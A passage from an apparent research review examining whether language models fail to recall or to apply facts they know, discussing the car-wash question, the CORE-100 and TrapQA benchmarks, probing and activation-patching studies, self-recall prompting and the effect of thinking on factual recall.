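The strictest standard requires a correctly worded rule to be in front of the model when it answers. Only Kim and colleagues tested this. With the rules supplied (condition A3), Solar Open was still wrong 37% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 6% of the time. If knowing the rules includes knowing which one takes priority, the fair comparison is with the condition that also supplies the relations between the rules, where the error rates fall to 23% and 3%. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model disregarded the supplied text.

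The results of Mancoridis and colleagues meet a slightly weaker standard, since the models could state the rule and the question specified which one to use. They support the claim that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can produce a correct example, at least for models released by early 2025. They don't show that the failures come from a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have.

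The medical and patent studies don't establish application failure under either standard. The low scores that Jullien and colleagues report could come from models that would recognise the danger of metformin if someone mentioned it but don't recall it unprompted. If the improvement that Wu and colleagues found is real, it also suggests that the model can recall the relevant knowledge when prompted, which would make the original errors failures of recall in context.

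Jullien and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of language models. But the results from tests that supplied the facts suggest that this weakness varies greatly between models and is small in the best ones, at least on multiple-choice questions that need only a few rules and no long procedure.

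## Do models bring in a known fact that the question leaves unsaid?

Exam questions usually make their subject clear, which helps a model recall the right rule, but everyday questions like the car-wash question often don't. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon tried the car-wash question on four leading models, and all four recommended walking the 50 metres. Li and colleagues report that the company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking, and only five models gave the right answer in all ten repeated attempts.

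A leading model has very likely stored the fact that the car has to be there, and once that fact is in context, the model has almost nothing left to work out. A model that answers "walk" has therefore probably failed to recall the fact in context. Showing this takes more than one question. Li and colleagues changed their method considerably between the two versions of their paper.

### What a hint can show

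The March 2026 version introduced the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions. In most of them, a tempting *cue*, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement, which Li and colleagues call a *constraint*. For example, a nearby petrol station may not repair tyres, and a person can't carry a sofa home on foot. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and a question counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%.

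Some questions included a small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car". Average accuracy was 59.2% without a hint and 74.5% with one. Li and colleagues took this gain as evidence that the models had the knowledge but failed to infer the constraint.

Emphasis adds no fact about car washes, so if it corrects the answer, the model probably already had the fact stored. But the revised version prints a full set of HOB questions, and they don't isolate the effect of the hint. The hinted question adds the words "at the car wash" and also rephrases the rest. The "explicit" question says that the car is parked at home and asks how to get it to the car wash, which is a different question. There is no matched control to show what rewording alone would do.

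The versions without the constraint had a similar problem. In the car-wash set, the user wants to collect a gift card for a friend's birthday instead of washing a car. The length of such rewrites differed from that of the originals by about ten words on average, so a model might have responded to any of several changes.

The revised version also undercuts another argument from March. Li and colleagues had suggested that models had trouble activating the constraint, rather than that the cue competed with it, because accuracy seemed no lower with strong cues than with weak ones. They later compared 19 scenarios that each had a strong, a medium and a weak cue. Models answered correctly 70.0% of the time with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, which suggests that the cue does compete with the constraint.

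### Pairs that differ in one fact

For the revised version, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios. Each scenario has one version in which the constraint holds and another in which a single edit removes it. The edit must reverse the action people prefer and change the length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to prefer the same action. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

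Many scenarios failed these checks, including the car-wash set with the gift card. The researchers also dropped one about replacing a watch battery, because many jewellers offer that service. Such cases would have penalised models for knowing about exceptions.

Li and colleagues score each model by its *selectivity*:

selectivity = *p*(constraint holds) − *p*(constraint removed),

where *p* is how often the model chooses the action that respects the constraint. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A perfect model scores 1.

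Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that respected the constraint every time the constraint held, so a test of those questions alone would show no errors. But it also chose that action 18% of the time when the edit had removed the constraint. Its selectivity is the difference between the two rates, 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

The table gives the results for all ten models, which Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 with seven answers per question. The selectivity figures come from unrounded rates.

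| Model | Constraint holds | Constraint removed | Selectivity | Constraint holds, presence questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
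| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The human raters had a selectivity of 0.87, with rates of 0.97 and 0.10. This comparison favors the humans, because the same ratings decided which scenarios entered the test. Under the four-out-of-five rule, human selectivity could not have fallen below 0.60. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher score therefore shows that a model can do well on these pairs, but not that it matches people in general.

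All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Missing a constraint is the more serious error, because someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives a short distance to deliver a lamp still delivers it. The correct answers for the edited questions are preferences, and some raters also chose the more cautious action. Selectivity weights both errors equally, so the two separate rates are more useful to a developer mainly worried about impossible advice.

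### Which constraints do models miss?

The fifth column of the table covers *presence* constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. The average constraint-respecting rate across the ten models was 0.73 on these questions and ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for the other four types of constraint, which include closed shops and tools that can't do the job. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

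Only 16 of the 100 scenarios involve presence, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they range widely, from 0.28 for Llama 4 Scout to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the successes may be due to the car-wash question being well known, since it may have appeared in newer models' training text. The pairs partly control for this, because a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would give the same answer after the edit.

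CORE-100 includes two other versions of each scenario. One adds a clause stating the constraint, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry. The other, a matched control, adds an irrelevant clause. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by no more than 0.023 in any model. Compared with this control, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 0.07 for the others.

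These gains look small because most models rarely missed the constraint in the first place. Llama 4 Scout's error rate fell from 19% with the irrelevant clause to 3% with the constraint stated, a drop of about five-sixths. GPT-OSS-120B's error rate fell from 14% to under 2%. Since the models nearly always chose correctly when given the fact, most of their errors look like recall failures rather than application failures.

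The clause makes application very easy, however. A person who reads that a couch is too heavy to carry has almost been told not to carry it. The comparison also can't distinguish a recall failure from a missing fact, because supplying the fact would correct both. The model isn't asked for the fact directly in any of CORE-100's four versions, so the argument that it knows the fact depends on how ordinary the fact is. That argument is persuasive for the car wash, and the researchers excluded scenarios whose constraints weren't common knowledge, such as a post office's rules on passport appointments.

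Having a model restate the task can also help it recall the constraint. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) used this method to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. The same method produced scores of only 0% to 30% inside the longer prompts of *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).

### How distance competes with the goal

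A model that used the constraint would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. For a trip to a coffee shop, its answer should depend on how far away the shop is. Li and colleagues tested this with seven open models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Rather than collect written answers, they calculated a score,

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. A positive score means that the model prefers walking.

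In every model, the scores for the car wash rose and fell with distance in much the same way as those for the coffee shop, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to the car wash at 1 kilometre and switched to driving at 2 kilometres. For the coffee shop, it switched at 5 kilometres. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance.

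Every model was more inclined to drive to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the goal did affect the decision. The March version described the effect of distance as nearly independent of the goal and 8.7 to 38 times as strong as the goal's effect. In the revised version, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on how the researchers changed the wording. They treat it only as a rough ranking, and now conclude that the distance cue sets the decision and the constraint shifts it.

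The sweep measures a model's immediate answer, without written reasoning. Qwen3-32B's answers favoured walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question, and also for a petrol station and a tyre shop. But when the model could write freely, its answers met 60% of the presence constraints in CORE-100. The scenarios differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can sometimes correct its immediate answer when it can write freely.

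### Do frequent associations outweigh the facts?

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for this contest in their study of TrapQA, a set of questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. They suggest that a model first picks out a feature of the prompt, called a *key*, and then retrieves a *task* that usually goes with it. "50 metres" is a key that goes with choosing transport by distance. "Car wash" is a key that should lead the model to check whether the plan is possible. If training text contains far more examples of the first pairing, the model will tend to answer "walk".

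Write *k*ₛ and *t*ₛ for the shortcut's key and task, and *k*\* and *t*\* for the correct ones. Let π be how often each pair occurs in training, *z* the prompt, *y*ₛ the shortcut answer and *y*\* the correct answer. Hu and colleagues derive that, approximately,

*P*(*y*ₛ | *z*) / *P*(*y*\* | *z*) ≥ [π(*k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / π(*k*\*, *t*\*)] × [*P*(*y*ₛ | *z*; *k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / *P*(*y*\* | *z*; *k*\*, *t*\*)].

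If the distance pairing is 20 times as common in training as the car-wash pairing, and each leads to its own answer with equal certainty, the model should be at least about 20 times as likely to say "walk" as "drive". This would hold even if the model could state the relevant fact when asked.

Much of this result comes from assuming that, once both keys are involved, nothing else in the prompt changes their relative weight. A model that used the user's goal to decide which key mattered would violate that assumption. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when training has shown the model both keys together and how one bears on the other. The formula therefore describes what would follow if a model relied on frequency, and experiments have to establish whether it does.

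TrapQA provides such a test in its questions about pairs of similar scientists, described earlier. Hu and colleagues put 2,925 of these questions to four model families, each at two levels of reasoning. When the prompt gave only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When it also contained both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

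Even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking had correctly answered a separate question about each scientist, it chose the wrong scientist 19.0% of the time. With high thinking, that rate fell to 2.6%. Across the eight configurations, models had answered both fact questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they chose wrongly, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so they look like failures to recall facts in context, as do most of the missed constraints in CORE-100.

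The evidence for frequency as the cause is weaker. Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. In every configuration, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for instance, made errors on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. If models simply favoured the scientist who appears more often in training, they should make more mistakes when the wrong candidate is more famous.

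They conclude that the shortcut must come from a more specific association, such as one between a scientist and a particular award or university. That would fit the formula, but testing it requires counting how often each connection appears in training text. Fame can also help a model recall the decisive fact, which might hide a bias towards famous names. In their revised version, Hu and colleagues describe their results more cautiously as "behavioral evidence" that missing knowledge alone can't explain some of the errors.

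TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions in which a tempting action conflicts with a practical constraint. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%. Each prompt contains the grounds for the constraint, so these errors are weaker evidence about recall than the answers to the car-wash question.

### Does the model represent the constraint without using it?

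Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, sought a more direct answer by examining the internals of two open models. They argue that the models represent the constraint while answering but don't pass it on to the part of the computation that makes the decision, which they describe as a problem of "routing" rather than knowledge.

Their first tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. They used it to distinguish prompts in which a constraint held from prompts in which it didn't, based on the activations at the last position in the prompt. Their second tool is *activation patching*. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint, copied the model's activations at the last position, and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that left the constraint unsaid. They used the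 two tools to test four conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers measured | Required result | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of the probe | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in probe accuracy between the two kinds of prompt | At most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing | Correlation between the probe's reading and the model's preference for the right answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
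| Repair | Change in that preference after patching | Above 1 nat | +6.4 nats | −0.07 nats |

A *nat* is a unit for differences between natural logarithms of probabilities. A preference of *x* nats for the right answer means that the model assigns it e*ˣ* times the probability of the wrong one. Patching raised Qwen3-14B's average preference from 1.40 nats (odds of about 4 to 1) to 7.78 nats (about 2,400 to 1). In GPT-OSS-20B, patching lowered the odds by about 7%, which is negligible.

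Repair also requires that patching leave the answer mostly unchanged when the constraint doesn't hold. Qwen3-14B's preference for the right answer on those prompts fell by only 0.84 nats, so it passed this test and met every condition except routing. Li, Krishnan and Padman call GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of a routing failure because the probe could detect the constraint but patching had no effect.

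### Could the probe be reading the wording?

The probe's accuracy supports the claim about knowledge only if the probe detects the constraint itself. It was trained on labels for which version of a scenario the model had read, and the versions also differ in wording, so it may be detecting the wording instead. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from HOB and collected their data in May 2026. CORE-100 wasn't validated until July, so the constraint-removed versions in their similarly named set, CORE100, are probably the older, looser rewrites.

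The researchers kept all versions of a scenario together when they divided the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising the words of one scenario. It could still have learned something that many rewrites share, such as greater length or an errand to collect something. This is a concern because the probe already reached 82% at layer 2 in GPT-OSS-20B and 80% at layer 3 in Qwen3-14B. A model has done little processing by then, so differences in wording may be enough to get the probe most of the way to the 80% threshold.

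The other conditions don't exclude this possibility. A probe that detected the style of the rewrites would do equally well on both kinds of prompt and so pass the symmetry test. Its readings would also have little to do with the model's decision, which would produce the weak correlations that the researchers interpret as a routing failure. Fairer tests would be to train the probe on pairs that differ by a word or two, or to check whether a classifier given only the text and its length can match the probe.

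Patching doesn't depend on the probe in the same way, because it copies all the activations at one position in a layer. The Qwen3-14B result is good evidence that the model can use information about the constraint, but that information came from a prompt that stated the constraint. The experiment therefore resembles the supplied-fact condition, except that the fact is supplied through activations instead of the prompt. It doesn't show that the model recalled the constraint when the prompt left it unsaid.

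The result is also an average over 100 scenarios, and the model already leaned towards the right answer before patching. A large rise in the average could come mainly from answers that were already correct, so "repair" may be too strong a word without a count of the wrong answers that patching corrected.

Patching may have had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B because the researchers patched only one position in one layer, and they note that a broader intervention might have worked. The model also may not have settled on an answer at the point where they measured it, since its preference before patching was only 0.49 nats when the constraint held and 0.05 nats when it didn't.

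### Were the constraint-absent answers marked correctly?

Li, Krishnan and Padman also claim that prompting a model to reason more carefully, or letting it think, mainly makes it over-apply constraints. This claim depends on answers marked by a language model, Qwen3-32B. The revised paper by Li and colleagues, which shares all three authors, shows how such marking can go wrong.

GPT-5.4 marked 480 answers from CORE-100 whose choices a program had already identified. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it agreed with the program every time. In a second run, the instructions also described the constraint from the original scenario, even for questions where the edit had removed it. GPT-5.4 then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those edited questions as wrong. A marker with this fault makes an accurate model appear to over-apply constraints nearly all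 the time.

The thinking-budget results in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* seem to come from a similar fault. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.76 on constraint-absent questions in the main test but only 0.17 to 0.20 in the test of different thinking budgets. Yet the researchers say DeepSeek R1 offers no way to set a budget, so the setting had no effect on it. Its accuracy when the constraint held also barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, constraint-absent accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.04 or less, and one entry is −0.02, although accuracy cannot be negative.

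The results for prompts that ask for careful reasoning are similarly doubtful. On average, these prompts appeared to increase over-application by more than 0.4. In CORE-100, where a program read the choices, asking for step-by-step reasoning or a list of preconditions increased it by at most 0.05. The pattern is hard to explain as an effect of thinking, but determining whether Qwen3-32B made the same mistake as GPT-5.4 would require checking the instructions it was given for each answer.

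This problem doesn't affect the probes or the patching, which involved no marker. It also doesn't explain all over-application, since CORE-100 found rates of 12% to 39% without relying on a marker. However, it undermines the division of models into those that over-apply constraints and those that miss them. GPT-OSS-120B belonged to the second group in the May data, but in CORE-100 it over-applied constraints 24% of the time and missed them 13% of the time.

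### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

Some models mention the unstated fact but still give advice that ignores it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model had to point out that the plan was impossible and decline to work it out.

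The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1%, but in another 44.0% it recognised the problem and then carried out the request anyway. These rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already got wrong. Every request also contains an impossibility, so a model that suspected a problem in every request would score well.

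The 44.0% can't be recall failures, since the fact appears in the model's answer. They fit the definition of an application failure, though the model may also have understood the problem and given the user what the request asked for. When the researchers asked about the underlying facts without the original task, models could often state them. These were cases where the model had already recognised the problem, so the result is weak evidence about cases where it never mentioned the problem. The drop in errors when CORE-100 states the constraint is better evidence about those cases.

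## What changes when the fact is stated before the question is answered?

On CORE-100, most errors caused by missing a constraint disappeared when the prompt stated the constraint. An experimenter can also get a model to use a fact without stating it, by asking the model to write down what it knows or by hinting that it has overlooked something.

The best-known test of a hint was done with people. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. One solution is to aim weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this without help. In one experiment, students memorised three stories before seeing the problem, including one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers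 along different roads. Of the students who then got the tumour problem without comment, 20% found the matching solution. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories would help, 92% did.

The hint didn't repeat the story or say which of the three to use. Most of the students evidently remembered the story and could apply it, but hadn't thought of it. If a model does better with a hint that doesn't give away the fact, that is evidence of the same problem.

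| Manipulation | Example for the egg recipe | If the answer improves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | "Does anything about La Paz affect the recipe?" | The model had the fact and could use it, but didn't see that it mattered | The fact may be missing, hard to recall or misapplied |
| Self-recall | "First write down any facts that affect cooking in La Paz." | The model had the fact and could find it once it searched | If the model wrote the fact down, suspect application; if not, suspect recall or a missing fact |
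| Supplied fact | "Water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz." | The fact was missing or the model hadn't recalled it | The model misapplied the sentence or disregarded it |

All three can also work by making the model doubt the obvious answer. A model that switches from "walk" to "drive" whenever a prompt sounds like a trick question would improve under each of them, so the basic test includes a version where the fact doesn't apply.

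### Early methods of self-recall

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2022), Jiacheng Liu, Alisa Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write a few relevant statements for another model to read before it answered a question. For example, the statements that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird help to fill the blank in "Penguins have ___ wings". The statements raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points on three sets of questions. But the model that answered, T5-11B, is smaller than GPT-3 and may not have stored the facts, so this was closer to supplying it with facts than to having it recall its own.

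In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a single model write a passage from memory, as if quoting an encyclopaedia, and then answer from that passage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Codex's share of exactly correct answers rose from about 31% to 36%. The higher figure comes from a majority vote over 20 recited passages, so the voting may account for some of the gain.

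*Step-back prompting* asks the model for a general principle instead of a specific fact. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ideal gas whose temperature doubles while its volume grows eightfold. The model first writes down the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, and then works out that the pressure falls to a quarter of its original value. On high-school physics questions, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L from 66.4% to 73.2%.

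Zheng, Mishra and colleagues also sorted the errors that remained. The model had stated a wrong or incomplete principle in fewer than 10% of them. The rest arose later, mostly from faulty reasoning or arithmetic. This is good evidence that stating the right principle is often not enough, but some of the later errors were recall failures, in which the model recalled another fact wrongly while working out the answer.

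These methods, like self-ask prompting, came before models trained to think. A thinking model can recall facts before it answers, without a special prompt.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Written reasoning helps with a two-hop question by splitting it into two simpler ones. It also helps models recall many single facts, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame, though it is less clear why. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning mainly recovers facts the model has stored.

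Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being right, then

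pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A fact that a model recalls on average once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@100 of 63%. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model and question set, often by more at high values of *k*, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So with thinking, the models reached answers that they almost never gave without it.

High values of *k* also reward varied guessing, because a model that names a different year each time will eventually name the right one. Calderon and colleagues ruled out more varied answers as the main reason thinking helps in their own data. Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to be the main reason either. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the multi-step questions, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

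They proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, regardless of content. To isolate this effect, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. First-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

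Elsewhere in the paper, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with ordinary thinking. If these figures are comparable with the filler results, meaningless filler produced about three-quarters of the gain in first-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. Filler fell further short of real reasoning when the model had many attempts.

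The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash misnamed the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@*k*, and a meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse.

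The example of the kings is not the best evidence for priming, because a list of the first nine also means the model doesn't have to count. The filter may also have missed some answers, since it removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but a name could stay in the list if it appeared for another reason. The comparison with filler still makes it likely that the facts themselves help.

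Given the filler result, a gain from self-recall in the basic test doesn't prove that the facts made the difference, because writing them down also gives the model more computation before it answers. A fair control would have the model write irrelevant text of the same length.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

Facts the model recalls for itself may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

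Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They plotted the two success rates for each question and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other; a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. This is limited evidence, because some of the rates rest on as few as ten answers, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if there is no real effect. A false fact may also be a result of reasoning that had already gone wrong. Inserting a false fact into otherwise sound reasoning would test directly whether it makes the answer wrong.

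Selecting only reasoning in which the model stated facts and all of them were correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, a system that can check these facts by searching the web could usually look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest using such checks in training to reward models for recalling correct facts.

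### A prompt that fixed the car-wash question

Jo tested several additions to the prompt for the car-wash question, in which the car wash is 100 metres away. The most effective was STAR, a technique for answering job-interview questions, in which the model sets out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 times under each condition.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers of "drive", out of 20 |
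|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and a profile of the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, profile and further background | 20 |

STAR contains no facts about cars, so the model must have supplied the missing fact itself. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

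Jo concludes that structured reasoning works better than added facts, because only six answers were right when the profile said that the user's car was parked in the driveway. But the fact the model had overlooked was that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and a true supplied-fact condition would have stated that. The small differences near the bottom of the table also mean little, because with 20 runs, a result of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

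After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With only this hint, the model corrected its answer in 95% of those runs, so it evidently had the fact and could apply it. But the question nearly states the problem, and Jo acknowledges that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same STAR instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a product that coaches people through job interviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 runs with the short STAR prompt. With the long prompt, it answered "drive" in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The follow-up didn't test the model without STAR, so it doesn't establish how much of the perfect score was due to STAR and how much to the newer model.

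Jo blames the failures on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model began its reply with "Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. That trial was not typical of the failures. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, so the long prompt seems to have kept the model from recalling the fact at all. The prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either could have had the same effect.

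### Self-recall prompts on CORE-100

Jo's studies use one question and have no version in which walking is right, so they can't rule out that STAR simply makes the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on CORE-100, where each scenario has such a version. They asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. They planned 12 comparisons in advance, one for each prompt on each of four models.

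Only one prompt improved selectivity by more than chance could explain. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041, from an already high 0.84. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B are the most informative cases because both missed enough constraints to leave room for improvement. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the rate at which it respected the constraint by only 0.004, while stating the constraint raised it by 0.066 compared with adding an irrelevant clause. For GPT-OSS-120B, listing the conditions lowered the rate by 0.031 and breaking down the goal lowered it by 0.054, but stating the constraint raised it by 0.12. Both models could use the fact once it was stated, but telling them to look for it did not noticeably help them find it. These errors seem harder to fix than those of Gick and Holyoak's students, who needed only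 a reason to search.

The test format may have contributed. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply. If the prompting tests kept that rule, a model that doesn't reason before replying would have had to choose before it listed anything, much like the model in Jo's long prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only model that improved, always reasons before it replies, but GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first and got worse.

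A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's rate of over-application by 0.31 but hardly changed its accuracy when the constraint held, so a test without paired questions would not have detected the harm.

HOB, an older question set by Li and colleagues, gave a misleading result of the opposite kind. Listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but lowered its score from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where a constraint applied, which the prompt was meant to help with. The whole gain came from questions where the constraint had been removed.

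### Rules that models have in front of them

Supplying the facts corrected many errors in KLEAR, whose questions need only a few rules. Longer procedures are a harder test of application. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to assume the answer was yes, read from left to right, and change the answer to no if it found a counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

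The researchers draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that a finite set of examples fits many rules. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have learned addition, or a rule that gives the same sums for those numbers and 5 for anything else. Correct answers therefore can't prove that a model follows the intended rule. In a second test, the researchers also checked the steps.

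Five models received a procedure for adding two numbers column by column. At each step, the model adds the last digit of each number and the carry, writes the new digit in front of the result so far, and removes the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, it writes 2 and carries 1, then writes 1 and carries 1, and finally puts the last 1 in front to get 112. The model had to record the state after every step. The procedure is the same for numbers of any length.

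With the rule, Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90% of pairs of five-digit numbers but only 39% of pairs of 35-digit numbers. The rule still helped with the 35-digit pairs, because the model got only 26% of them right when it answered directly and 14% when it reasoned in its own way. The other models generally did worse with the rule than with the better of those two prompts.

Most of Qwen3-32B's correct sums didn't come from the rule. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step and ended with a recorded state that would give 100,000, but still gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own recorded steps. According to the paper's main text, the model carried out the whole procedure correctly for 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums, but the appendix describes no such cases, even under lenient marking. Either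 way, marking only the sums would have greatly overestimated how well the model followed the rule.

Barman and colleagues also had models write the rule themselves. For example, a model read a word problem about a farmer who sells her spare eggs, wrote the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then had to apply it to a problem with the same structure and new numbers. When Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula, it solved 181 of 191 new problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 of 191 when the largest number had 13 digits. Since the formula was correct and in the prompt, most of these additional errors are probably execution failures. Writing a formula didn't help with the large numbers either, since the model solved 43.5% of all the problems when it wrote and applied one and 45.3% when it was given the same numbers listed by variable without a formula.

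The study appeared in 2026, but its largest models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off thinking in the Qwen models. The results therefore provide little evidence about newer models that can work through a procedure before they answer.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason before answering. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles but failed completely by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

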